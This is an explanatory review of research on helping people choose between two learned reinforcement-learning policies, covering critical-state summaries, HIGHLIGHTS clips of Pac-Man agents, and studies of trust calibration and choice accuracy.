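# Explanations that help people choose between two learned agent policies

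## What it means to choose between two learned policies

A learned policy is a rule for acting that an AI system acquires through training. Such policies drive cars, play games and move robot arms. The rule is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it, so anyone choosing between two policies must rely on evidence of how they behave. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply such evidence. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Much less work deals with comparing two policies than with explaining one. Most of the work on comparison consists of experiments in which people see some material about both policies and say which is better.

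Suppose a commuter can subscribe to one of two self-driving services whose published crash rates are close. As a real example of such a rate, the robotaxi company Waymo recorded 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a good reason to prefer the robotaxi to an average human driver. It is a weaker guide for someone who rides in only one city, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two services whose rates match.

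Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, describe a passenger who hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident but still has no way of knowing which situations it cannot handle. For their main experiment, they trained two driving policies in a simulator. One crashed on average once every 700 timesteps (ticks of the simulator's clock) and the other once every 640, about 9% more often. Yet the slightly worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. The crash rates are probably so close partly because the simulated car could steer but not brake, so both policies had many crashes that no steering would have prevented.

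### A grid of six squares

A toy example can introduce the vocabulary. A robot is on a grid two squares high and three wide. The top middle square is the goal and the bottom middle square is a pit.

The robot is the *agent*, the thing that acts. Its *state* is the situation it is in at one moment. Here that is just the square it occupies, but for a car it would be the positions and speeds of all the traffic around it. An *action* is a move into a neighbouring square. Each action brings a numerical *reward* of −1 for moving to an ordinary square, +10 for reaching the goal, or −10 for falling into the pit. An *episode* is one run from the start to either the goal or the pit, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. A *policy* picks an action in every state. A *rollout* is an unedited recording of a policy acting over a stretch of time.

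Two policies, A and B, both step sideways into the goal from either top corner. Policy A also reaches the goal from the bottom left corner, by going up and then right, but from the bottom right corner it steps left into the pit. Policy B is the mirror image. Episodes begin in each of the four corners equally often.

| Starting square | Return of policy A | Return of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 10 | 10 |
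| Top right | 10 | 10 |
| Bottom left | 9 | −10 |
| Bottom right | −10 | 9 |
| Average | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Policies A and B have the same average return and the same success rate of 75%. But if every trip starts in the bottom left corner, policy A always gets 9 and policy B always gets −10. The average holds only for the mix of starting squares that produced it. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it met in training. After such a shift, two policies that used to have equal average returns may have very different ones.

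Watching the policies run may not solve the problem either. Each policy succeeds in three episodes out of four, so a person who watches one random episode of each has a 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, chance of seeing both succeed.

One more term does much of the work in this literature. A *Q-value* is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. In symbols,

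$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right],$$

where the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, follows policy π from then on, and collects the rewards *r*. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less; on the grid it can stay at 1. For policy A in the bottom left corner, going up has a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9 and going right has one of −10, a gap of 19. In the top left corner, going right is worth 10. Going down is worth 8, because the robot merely loses two points on the detour and then reaches the goal anyway. The choice matters far more in the bottom corner, which makes it a *critical state*; studies differ in the formula they use to find such states.

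An action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Stepping down from the top right corner is worth 8 under policy B, because the agent then climbs back out and reaches the goal, but −11 under policy A, because it continues into the pit.

Those are exact values, but a trained agent has only estimates. Suppose policy A walks into the pit from the bottom right because it learned estimates of 9.5 for going left and 9 for going up. The estimated gap of 0.5 makes the choice look unimportant, although the true gap is 19. A method that uses a policy's own Q-values to decide which moments to show people can therefore skip the place where the policy fails.

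### Five kinds of evidence

The commuter could get several kinds of information about the two services. A *summary statistic* condenses many episodes into one figure, such as a crash rate, a win rate or how often the agent brakes. An unselected rollout shows the policy acting for a minute or so, including the dull stretches. Selected states or clips show only the moments that a formula ranks as important, and a few of them are meant to convey how the policy behaves in general. A direct contrast shows what each policy does in the same *disagreement state*, a state where they choose different actions. A text describes the policy's habits.

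On the grid, both policies have the same statistic, 4.75, but comparing them directly points to the two bottom corners. A one-line explanation that policy A falls into the pit from the bottom right would be enough to choose between them, if it were true. Real driving has far too many states to list every disagreement, so someone has to decide which ones to show people.

### Better by what measure

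To judge whether people chose well, an experimenter needs a measure of which policy is better, usually a score. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) asked people to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and used the average game score to determine which agent was better. *Choice accuracy* is the share of decisions in which people pick the better policy by the chosen measure, and guessing between two policies gives 50% on average.

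Amitai and Amir acknowledge that outside the laboratory there may be no single correct choice between two policies, since some buyers want a self-driving car that puts safety very high and others would give up some caution to arrive sooner. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways in which policies can differ. A difference is ability-based if one policy is better trained, and preference-based if both policies do the job competently but balance goals differently. In their example, a car merging into a lane where another vehicle is driving can either drop back and merge behind it or speed up and merge in front. Both manoeuvres work, so a passenger should pick the car whose style suits them.

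Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one service takes 30 minutes for the commute and brakes hard once in ten trips, while another takes 25 minutes and brakes hard three times in ten. The faster service saves five minutes per trip but adds an average of 0.2 hard stops. The slower service suits anyone who would give up more than 25 minutes to avoid one hard stop, and the faster one suits anyone who would give up less. An experimenter who marked either person's choice as wrong would be measuring their preferences.

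It is hard to tell whether two policies disagree because they have different preferences or because one is less able. Gajcin and colleagues count a disagreement as preference-based if both policies are confident in their different actions, assign similar values to the situation they start from, and assign similar values to where they end up after a fixed number of steps. All three checks use the policies' own Q-values, so the test can misclassify a defect as a preference if a badly trained policy overrates a poor outcome.

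### Choosing well and feeling well informed

Experimenters often ask people how sure they are of their choice, which measures *confidence*, and how good they found the explanation, which measures *satisfaction*. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They hypothesize that a good and satisfying explanation improves the user's mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. This hypothesis needs testing because people can easily feel that they understand a system when they don't.

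In Amitai and Amir's experiment, people who saw the two Frogger agents disagreeing chose the better one more often than people who saw a separate summary of each, but the groups did not differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) separates satisfaction from performance more deliberately, though in another domain. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security pensions and were then tested without help. One group had received explanations with usable content, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later. A second had received "placebic" explanations, which only restated what was already on the screen, and a third had received none. The average test error was 2.52 years with usable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The two groups that received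 explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

The results are more mixed than that summary suggests. The usable explanations clearly worked better than the empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation was significant only for the bonus money people earned, not for the size of their errors. Some of the ratings were informative, since people who did well in the test also tended to say that the practice had prepared them well. The participants were also learning a rule about pensions, not choosing between agents. Still, the study gives good reason not to accept "users liked it" as evidence that they learned anything.

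### Appropriate trust

The standard account of trust comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is a behavior. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of capability. It leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the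 benefit.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of *appropriate trust* and noted that writers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. For a learned policy, a workable definition is relying on the policy where it performs well and not where it fails.

Lee and See describe two further properties of trust that matter when comparing policies. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A commuter who overtrusts both services by the same amount is poorly calibrated but will still pick the better one. But if a commuter trusts a good car and a bad car almost equally, their resolution is poor and their choice is close to random. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to particular functions or moments. On the grid, a person whose trust is specific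 would trust policy A everywhere except in the bottom right corner.

Researchers measure trust in at least four ways, and the results are not interchangeable. The simplest is a rating. Hoffman and colleagues note that a minimal scale needs only two questions, about whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Huang and colleagues collected ratings and also asked people whether they would take control from the policy in particular situations, which can reveal whether people trust it when they shouldn't. A third measure is *delegation*, which means letting the agent act instead of acting oneself. Lee and See point out that reliance depends on self-confidence and workload as well as trust, so delegation depends partly on how good people think they are at the task. The fourth measure, choosing one agent over another, shows only relative preference,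 since a person can prefer one car to another but be unwilling to ride in either.

These measures can diverge. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought people's confidence in it closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

A rise in trust does not by itself make an explanation successful. Lee and See's design rule is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Suppose a person rates two policies at 4 out of 7 each, and one of them is dangerous. An explanation that lifts both ratings to 6 raises average trust by two points, but it leaves them tied and makes the dangerous policy more likely to be used. An explanation that raises the safer policy to 5 and lowers the dangerous one to 3 is far more useful, even though average trust stays the same.

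The way evidence is presented can also change how much people trust a system, even when the information is the same. In research that Lee and See review, pilots followed an aid's advice blindly more often when it included detailed pictures, and people reacted more emotionally to specific instances and striking images than to abstract data. A clip of one near miss may therefore influence the commuter more than a crash rate based on millions of miles.

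## Critical states compared with a win rate, a rollout and random states

The two driving policies with nearly equal crash rates come from an experiment based on the idea that people don't need to know what a robot would do in every situation. A car on an empty stretch of highway can drift slightly left or right without consequence, but if the car in front slams on its brakes, most responses end badly. Huang and colleagues proposed using the policy's own numbers to pick out such dangerous moments and showing people only those, so that they could decide whether to use the policy at all and when to take over from it.

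### Two definitions of a critical state

Many learned policies are stochastic, meaning that they assign a probability to every action and then draw one. *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all actions are equally likely. Under the entropy definition, a state *s* is critical if the policy is nearly decided there, so that its entropy *H* falls below some threshold *t*:

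$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s) < t$$

The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s) > t$$

Here $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the unweighted average of the Q-values of all actions available in *s*. The left-hand side is the policy's estimate of the loss from acting at random for one step instead of taking the best action.

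On the six-square grid, policy A's two actions in the bottom left corner are worth 9 and −10. The corner's score is the better action's value minus the average of −0.5, which is 9.5. In the top left corner, the actions are worth 10 and 8, so the score is 1. In the bottom right corner, policy A's mistaken estimates are 9.5 and 9, so the score is 0.25. A threshold of 5 keeps the bottom left corner and excludes the other two.

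Subtracting the average also makes the score depend on how many of the actions are bad. Suppose a car has 200 possible steering angles. If one of them is worth 10 and the other 199 are worth −10, the score is 19.9. If 199 are worth 10 and only one is worth −10, the score is 0.1. So this definition finds moments that demand a particular response, and it mostly ignores moments where only one particular blunder is fatal. (A formula that compares the best action with the worst gives 20 in both cases.)

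The entropy definition needs a policy that stays undecided when nothing is at stake, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee one. A policy trained only for reward may always pick an action worth 10 over one worth 9.99, and then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which pays the policy a bonus for randomness at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

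The policy earns the bonus by acting randomly where its actions hardly matter, and gives it up where they do. The constant α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the training method they used, notes that the objective becomes the ordinary one as α shrinks to zero.

Suppose a policy in the grid picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, using the Q-values above. When α is 2, it takes the better action about 73% of the time in the top left corner and more than 99.9% of the time in the bottom left. When α is 0.1, it takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time in both, so entropy no longer distinguishes the two corners.

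Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can get the entropy bonus without acting randomly. For example, if a simulator clips every steering command above 1 to 1, a policy can vary its commands randomly between 1 and 5 and still steer identically each time.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested how well such scores match the real stakes. They replayed moments from two Atari games many times, substituting random actions for the agent's own, and measured how much reward the agent lost. They compared that loss with a close relative of the Q-value score, the gap between the best and worst action. The relationship was noisy and weak. In the shooting game Beamrider, the score just before an agent's death was among the top 5% of all that agent's scores in 47% of cases for one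 agent and 22% for another, so a score like this does better than chance but still misses many dangerous moments.

The low-entropy rule can even select the less critical states. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. They resampled the agent's action in 294 states and counted a state as critical if the final reward varied a lot as a result. The critical states had higher entropy than the rest (p = 0.002).

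Much of the contradiction comes from the definitions. Huang's score compares the best action with random ones, whereas Shen and colleagues' CARL measure looks at how much the outcome depends on which action the policy happens to sample. If a car brakes for a pedestrian every time, the state is critical by Huang's score but not by the CARL measure, because resampling the action would just produce more braking. *Critical-State RL* (2026), also about language-model agents, requires both that the best action beat a reference policy's average by some margin and that the current policy's own choices still differ in value. Those conditions make sense for deciding where further training will help, but they exclude the braking, which a passenger deciding whether to get into the car wants to see.

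### From 10,000 moments to ten pictures

Critical states often resemble each other, and people learn little from seeing the same near miss repeatedly. For their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps and kept the 10% of states with the highest scores. They grouped those 1,000 states into ten clusters with k-means++, a standard algorithm, and showed people the highest-scoring state from each cluster. The algorithm measured similarity using the output of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers the network computes just before its answer.

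So each picture represents about a hundred moments, and the viewer has to guess which ones. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, explicitly assumes that people generalize to similar states in the way the network does. It explains that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because a large enough network can act in any way outside the states shown, so no short list of examples determines its behavior. Viewers are also supposed to learn from what the ten states leave out, by inferring that the policy has no strong preference in situations unlike the ones they saw.

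People are not very good at this kind of extrapolation. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave 147 people a summary of a policy and asked them to predict the policy's actions in nine states that were not in the summary. In a simulator of HIV treatment, with four possible actions, people got 33% or 45% right, depending on how the researchers built the summary. In a grid world, where guessing would give 20%, they got 37% or 38%. Lage and colleagues chose their examples to suit simulated learners, not by criticality, so the study does not directly test Huang's method. But the results are a bad sign for any method that relies on people inferring a whole policy from one or two dozen examples.

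The score also takes no account of the viewer. Selecting states by entropy or by Q-value gaps ignores what people already believe, according to a paper on policy summaries in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). A passenger who already assumes that a car stops at red lights gains little from a picture of it doing so.

### Knowing when to take control

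Huang and colleagues also argue that someone who has seen a policy's critical states is better placed to supervise it. They assume that the supervisor is an expert with a set of states in mind that she herself considers critical. She compares the policy's set with her own and may find three kinds of error:

- A *false positive* is a state that only the policy's set contains, such as one where the car ahead is still far away and the policy treats slowing down as urgent.
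- A *false negative* is a state that only her set contains, such as a red light missing from the policy's critical states.
- A *wrong action* is a mistaken move in a state that belongs to both sets.

Any of these is a reason not to use the policy. If she spots none and lets the policy run, every situation it encounters falls into one of three cases.

| Does she consider the state critical? | Is it among the policy's critical states? | What she should do |
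|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the policy alone, because the action hardly matters |
| Yes | Yes | Leave it alone, because she has seen and approved what it does |
| Yes | No | Take control, because the policy has missed the danger |

Without seeing the critical states, she could not tell a danger that the policy handles from one that it has missed. She would have to take over every time or leave the outcome to chance.

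Each line of the table assumes more than it appears to. Leaving the policy alone in states she considers harmless is safe only if she is right about them, and a novice could be badly wrong. When a state belongs to both sets, she has approved only ten of the 1,000 states, and the policy could act wrongly in any of the other 990. A state missing from the ten pictures may still be in the policy's full set.

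Even a true absence doesn't prove that the policy will blunder, because it may still pick the right action by a small margin. The 10% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since it returns 1,000 states out of 10,000 however many of them are dangerous. On a quiet road, those 1,000 would include many harmless moments that look like false positives, and on a chaotic road they would leave out real dangers.

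### Pong with planted errors

Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice errors in critical states in Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. They built the sets of critical states by hand, rather than taking them from trained policies, so that each set contained at most one error. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them among six conditions, about twelve per condition.

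Everyone first looked at six game positions and marked the ones where the next move was critical. They agreed on two, both with the ball about to arrive at the paddle. Then they learned something about the policy:

| Condition | What people learned about the policy |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Only the sentence "this policy wins in 95% of cases" |
| Correct | It acts correctly in states similar to both critical positions |
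| False negative | One of the two correct critical states, with the other missing |
| False positive (a weak and a strong version) | At least one correct critical state, plus one that should not count as critical |
| Wrong action | One correct critical state, plus one in which the paddle makes the wrong move |

Finally, people rated the policy on five-point scales and went through the six positions again, answering yes or no to whether they would take control in each.

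People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 on all three; a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower these ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often at the two critical positions, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

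That complicates the argument about supervision. According to the table, a supervisor should take control when the policy has missed a danger, which requires her to notice that something is missing from what she saw. Unlike a paddle moving the wrong way, a missing state isn't visible in the picture. People who had just marked both critical positions themselves and then saw a set covering only one rated the policy about as highly as people who saw both. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Noticing that a state is missing from ten highway scenes is presumably no easier.

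Wrong actions also made people distrust the policy more broadly than they should have. People in that condition took control more often than those in the correct condition at one of the critical positions (p = 0.05) and also at a position where the move hardly mattered (p < 0.01). In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity.

At the critical positions, almost half of the people who had seen only correct behaviour still said they would take over. This is a loose estimate because the condition had only about twelve people. If exactly six of twelve had said so, the 95% confidence interval would run from 21% to 79%. But a substantial number of needless takeovers isn't surprising, because participants didn't have to grab a paddle in time and lost nothing by interfering. With no penalty for taking control, a person should do it whenever they think they are less likely than the policy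 to miss the ball, and two pictures of successful play may not persuade a confident Pong player otherwise. Taking control is a useful measure of trust because it ties trust to a particular moment, but it also depends on self-confidence and on the effort or penalty involved in stepping in.

People who saw the correct set tended to take over less at the critical positions than people who read that the policy wins 95% of its games. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trend and report no test for it. The two groups also received different information, because a policy that wins 95% of its games loses some, whereas the correct set contains no failures.

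### Two policies on a highway

The main experiment compared two real trained policies that steered a car past slower traffic in a top-down highway simulator. The car earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for getting close to other cars, straying from the middle of its lane and steering sharply. The better policy, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once per 700 timesteps, and the worse one, trained for 3,000, crashed once per 640. It takes a great deal of driving to distinguish that difference from luck.

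Sixty people took part, twenty in each of three groups. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another watched a one-minute rollout of each, and the third saw how each policy acted in randomly selected states. Huang and colleagues intended the rollout and the random states to approximate what a user would happen to see over time. All participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to take control from each policy in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. Two of the critical situations were simple ones that only the better policy handled successfully.

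| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the gap in trust ratings between the policies depend on what people saw? | F(2,57) = 2.37 | p = 0.1 |
| Did people who saw critical states rate the better policy higher? | Post-hoc comparison | In the right direction, not significant |
| Did they agree more with the better policy's choice of critical states? | F(1,19) = 7.92 | p = 0.01 |
| Did willingness to take control depend on what people saw? | F(2,57) = 5.57 | p = 0.006 |
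| Did the gap in willingness to take control depend on what people saw? | F(2,777) = 5.30 | p = 0.005 |
| Did people who saw critical states take control more from the worse policy? | Post-hoc comparison | p = 0.001 |

The group that saw critical states rated the better policy more favourably on all five questions. The rollout group also tended to favour it, but less consistently, and the group that saw random states rated the two policies about equally. None of the differences in trust, willingness to deploy or perceived need for help was statistically significant. Only the group that saw critical states distinguished significantly between the policies on taking control.

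The effects at p = 0.006 and p = 0.005 should be judged separately. The first reflects a general rise in trust, because people who saw critical states were less inclined to take control from either policy. The second is about telling the policies apart. Suppose (with invented numbers) that people who watch a rollout rate their willingness to take control at 4 for both policies, and that people who see critical states rate it at 3 for the better policy and 3.5 for the worse. The half-point gap between the policies is useful, but people are also half a point less willing to take over from the worse policy, which is bad in the situations that policy can't handle.

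If people recognized where the worse policy was weak, they should have taken control from it in the two simple situations where it fails, and left the better policy alone there. Huang and colleagues tested the seven critical situations together, so their significant result doesn't show whether people recognized those weaknesses or were slightly more wary of the worse policy everywhere.

The takeover results were significant and the trust ratings were not, which might mean that behaviour reveals something that ratings miss. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several studies in which self-reported trust and behaviour diverge. The difference may also arise because the takeover measure had more data. Each person gave one trust rating per policy but seven answers about taking control in critical situations, which makes 840 answers from 60 people. The 777 in the test's degrees of freedom implies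 that the analysis treated those answers almost as separate observations, after allowing for each person's general tendency to intervene. If people also differ in how strongly they react to the difference between the policies, the analysis overstates the evidence. "Taking control" was also, again, an answer about a picture on a questionnaire, so it is closer to a rating than to actually taking control.

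A bigger reason for caution is that the study used only one pair of policies and one set of ten states for each. Two of the worse policy's critical states were false positives, and on average its states showed simpler traffic. People may have judged it worse because its critical states looked odd, without learning anything about where it fails. That oddness would still be a useful signal if worse policies usually have odder critical states, but one pair can't establish this, even with twenty more participants. Another training run might produce a bad policy whose ten states all look sensible.

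### The comparisons that are missing

No study compared critical states, rollouts and win rates on the same two trained policies. Only the Pong study included a win rate, and its policies were fictional. Participants in the highway study didn't receive the crash rates, 700 and 640, so the experiment can't show whether ten critical states help people choose better than those two figures do, or whether they help someone who already has the figures. The commuter choosing between two car services would normally have at least the crash rates.

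Huang and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to pick a policy, although every participant in the highway study had seen both. They reported average ratings, which aren't enough to calculate choice accuracy. The better policy could lead by an average of 0.3 points because 30% of people rated it one point higher and the rest saw no difference, or because 65% rated it one point higher and 35% one point lower. If ties are broken by a coin toss, choice accuracy is 65% in both cases. But if 10% rated the better policy three points higher and the rest saw no difference, the average lead would still be 0.3 points, while choice accuracy would be only 55%.

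The comparison with a rollout also changed both the format and the selection of states. A rollout shows continuous driving, including what leads up to a dangerous moment, while the critical states show isolated situations. The comparison with random states is easier to interpret because the main difference is which states people saw. It supports the narrower claim that people who judge a policy from isolated states should not be shown random ones.

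### A high score with senseless critical states

Huang and colleagues end by asking whether people should trust a policy that performs very well, at least in the environment where it trained, but whose critical states make no sense. They leave the question open but suspect the answer is no. They think such a policy hasn't really learned the task and will probably fail in situations unlike its training.

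Results from Pong give some support to this worry. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the computer opponent in the Atari version follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, high-scoring agents fell to the level of random play.

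A high score can therefore conceal a policy that has learned the wrong thing, and so can sensible critical states. In this case, the critical states probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. As long as the opponent is visible, such an agent moves its paddle to the right place when the ball comes near, and a person looking at those moments would approve of them.

Senseless critical states, on the other hand, can belong to a policy that plays very well. One of Grushin and colleagues' Pong agents averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. They concluded that an agent's performance doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of its criticality score. A method such as Soft Actor-Critic learns the policy and the Q-values side by side, so the policy can choose the right action in a state even when the Q-value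 estimates there are wrong.

A viewer can also be wrong about which states are critical. The strong Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The shot required a precise series of actions, including lining up the paddle to hit the ball at a particular angle. For such an agent, the exact position of the paddle could matter well before the ball arrives. A viewer who thinks Pong is only about reaching the ball in time might call a critical state from that moment a false positive.

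These cases suggest treating the three kinds of error differently. A wrong action in a critical state is direct evidence of a defect, even if the policy has an excellent score, because the situation may be too rare to affect the average. A false positive or false negative is weaker evidence, since the fault may lie in the Q-values or in the viewer's understanding of the game, but it is a reason to run the policy from that state and see what happens.

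## Clips of important moments from Pac-Man agents

A short clip can show how an agent reached a critical state and what happened next, while a still picture shows only what the policy does at that moment. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed the best-known method for choosing such clips, and unlike Huang and colleagues, they asked people to choose between agents. In Saulières's survey, 13 works summarize a policy through selected sequences of play, and only two compare policies directly. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline, even for *From Actions to Words* (2025), which replaces clips with text.

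Amir and Amir wanted to spare people from watching unedited recordings. A self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic, and a bored viewer may give up before anything important happens. They compared their clips to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players. A policy summary should also include failures, however, which scouting videos often leave out.

### How the algorithm picks five clips

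HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by *state importance*, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

$$I(s)=Q^{\pi}(s,a_{\text{best}})-Q^{\pi}(s,a_{\text{worst}})$$

Here $a_{\text{best}}$ and $a_{\text{worst}}$ are the actions that the policy values most and least in state *s*. The gap is the policy's own estimate of what it would lose by making the worst available move instead of the best one. The agent plays 50 games, and the algorithm builds the summary as they run:

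1. It keeps the last 40 states and actions in a buffer.
2. It calculates the importance of the current state.
3. If the list of clips has fewer than five entries, the state gets a place. If the list is full, the state gets in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring entry, which then drops out.
4. Ten steps later, the algorithm saves the buffer as the clip. It contains the important state, the 29 states before it and the ten after it.
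5. After a state gets in, the algorithm accepts no new one until 50 steps have passed, so that clips don't overlap.

Because of the last rule, the summary doesn't necessarily contain the five highest-scoring moments. Suppose a state with a score of 40 gets onto the list, and 20 steps later the agent reaches a state with a score of 90. The algorithm ignores the second state because it falls within the gap, and the first clip ends too early to show it. However, working this way lets the algorithm run while the agent is playing and use little memory.

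Another problem is repetition, since the five most important moments in Pac-Man could all be narrow escapes from ghosts. Amir and Amir therefore made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar state already on the list instead of the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the list holds four escapes, scored 90, 85, 80 and 70, and one clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet, scored 30. The agent then makes another escape, scored 88, which most resembles the one scored 85. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet clip with the new escape, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would replace the escape scored 85.

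HIGHLIGHTS-DIV protects variety already on the list, but it isn't very good at adding any. If escapes filled all five places, a power pellet with a score of 30 could never get on the list, because even the escape most similar to it would have a higher score. A later version, described below, avoids this by recording the games first, then going down the ranking from the top and skipping any state too similar to one already chosen.

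### Three formulas that disagree

HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the lowest Q-value from the highest, the score that Huang and colleagues used subtracts the average, and a third formula subtracts the second-highest. Two states with four possible moves each illustrate how much this matters. The moves are worth 10, 9, 9 and 0 in state X, and 10, 4, 4 and 4 in state Y.

| Formula | State X (10, 9, 9, 0) | State Y (10, 4, 4, 4) | Ranked higher |
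|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 6 | X |
| Highest minus average | 3 | 4.5 | Y |
| Highest minus second-highest | 1 | 6 | Y |

In state X, three moves are fine and one is a disaster. In state Y, only one move is good. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) uses a fourth measure, the variance of the Q-values. The variance is 16.5 for X and 6.75 for Y, so this measure ranks X as more important, as HIGHLIGHTS does.

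For someone choosing between agents, state Y is probably the better one to watch. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will make the move worth 10 in both states. That is weak evidence of skill in state X, because an agent moving at random would avoid the disaster three times out of four, whereas it would find the good move in state Y only one time in four. But subtracting the second-highest value from the highest can give a dangerous state a low score. If the moves are worth 10, 9.9, 0 and 0, the score is only 0.1 even though half of them are disastrous.

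Amir and Amir also warn that their formula may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. All of these formulas need Q-values, which some methods don't produce. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses entropy instead for that reason.

### Choosing a player

Amir and Amir tested the clips on Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets worth 10 points each while ghosts give chase. A power pellet is worth 50 points and lets the player eat ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. They trained three agents for different lengths of time:

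| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 200 episodes | 2,262 |
| 400 episodes | 2,732 |
| 2,000 episodes | 3,826 |

The two weaker agents are the hardest pair to tell apart, with a difference of 470 points. The easiest pair is the weakest and the strongest, which differ by 1,564.

Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play for them. They earned a ten-cent bonus each time they picked the better agent. The clips did not show the score, so participants had to judge how the agents played. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary.

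In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips and "first-seen" clips, which came from the start of the agent's play. First-seen clips show what a person would see if they watched the agent until they ran out of time. In the second experiment, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. For example, if people are right 60% of the time with random clips, their odds are 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.38, the odds in the other condition would be 3.57, so people would be right 78% of the time.

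| Comparison | People | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first-seen clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 48 | 4.2 |

All five differences are statistically significant. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. In the second experiment, it beat them on all three pairs, and it did so again when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

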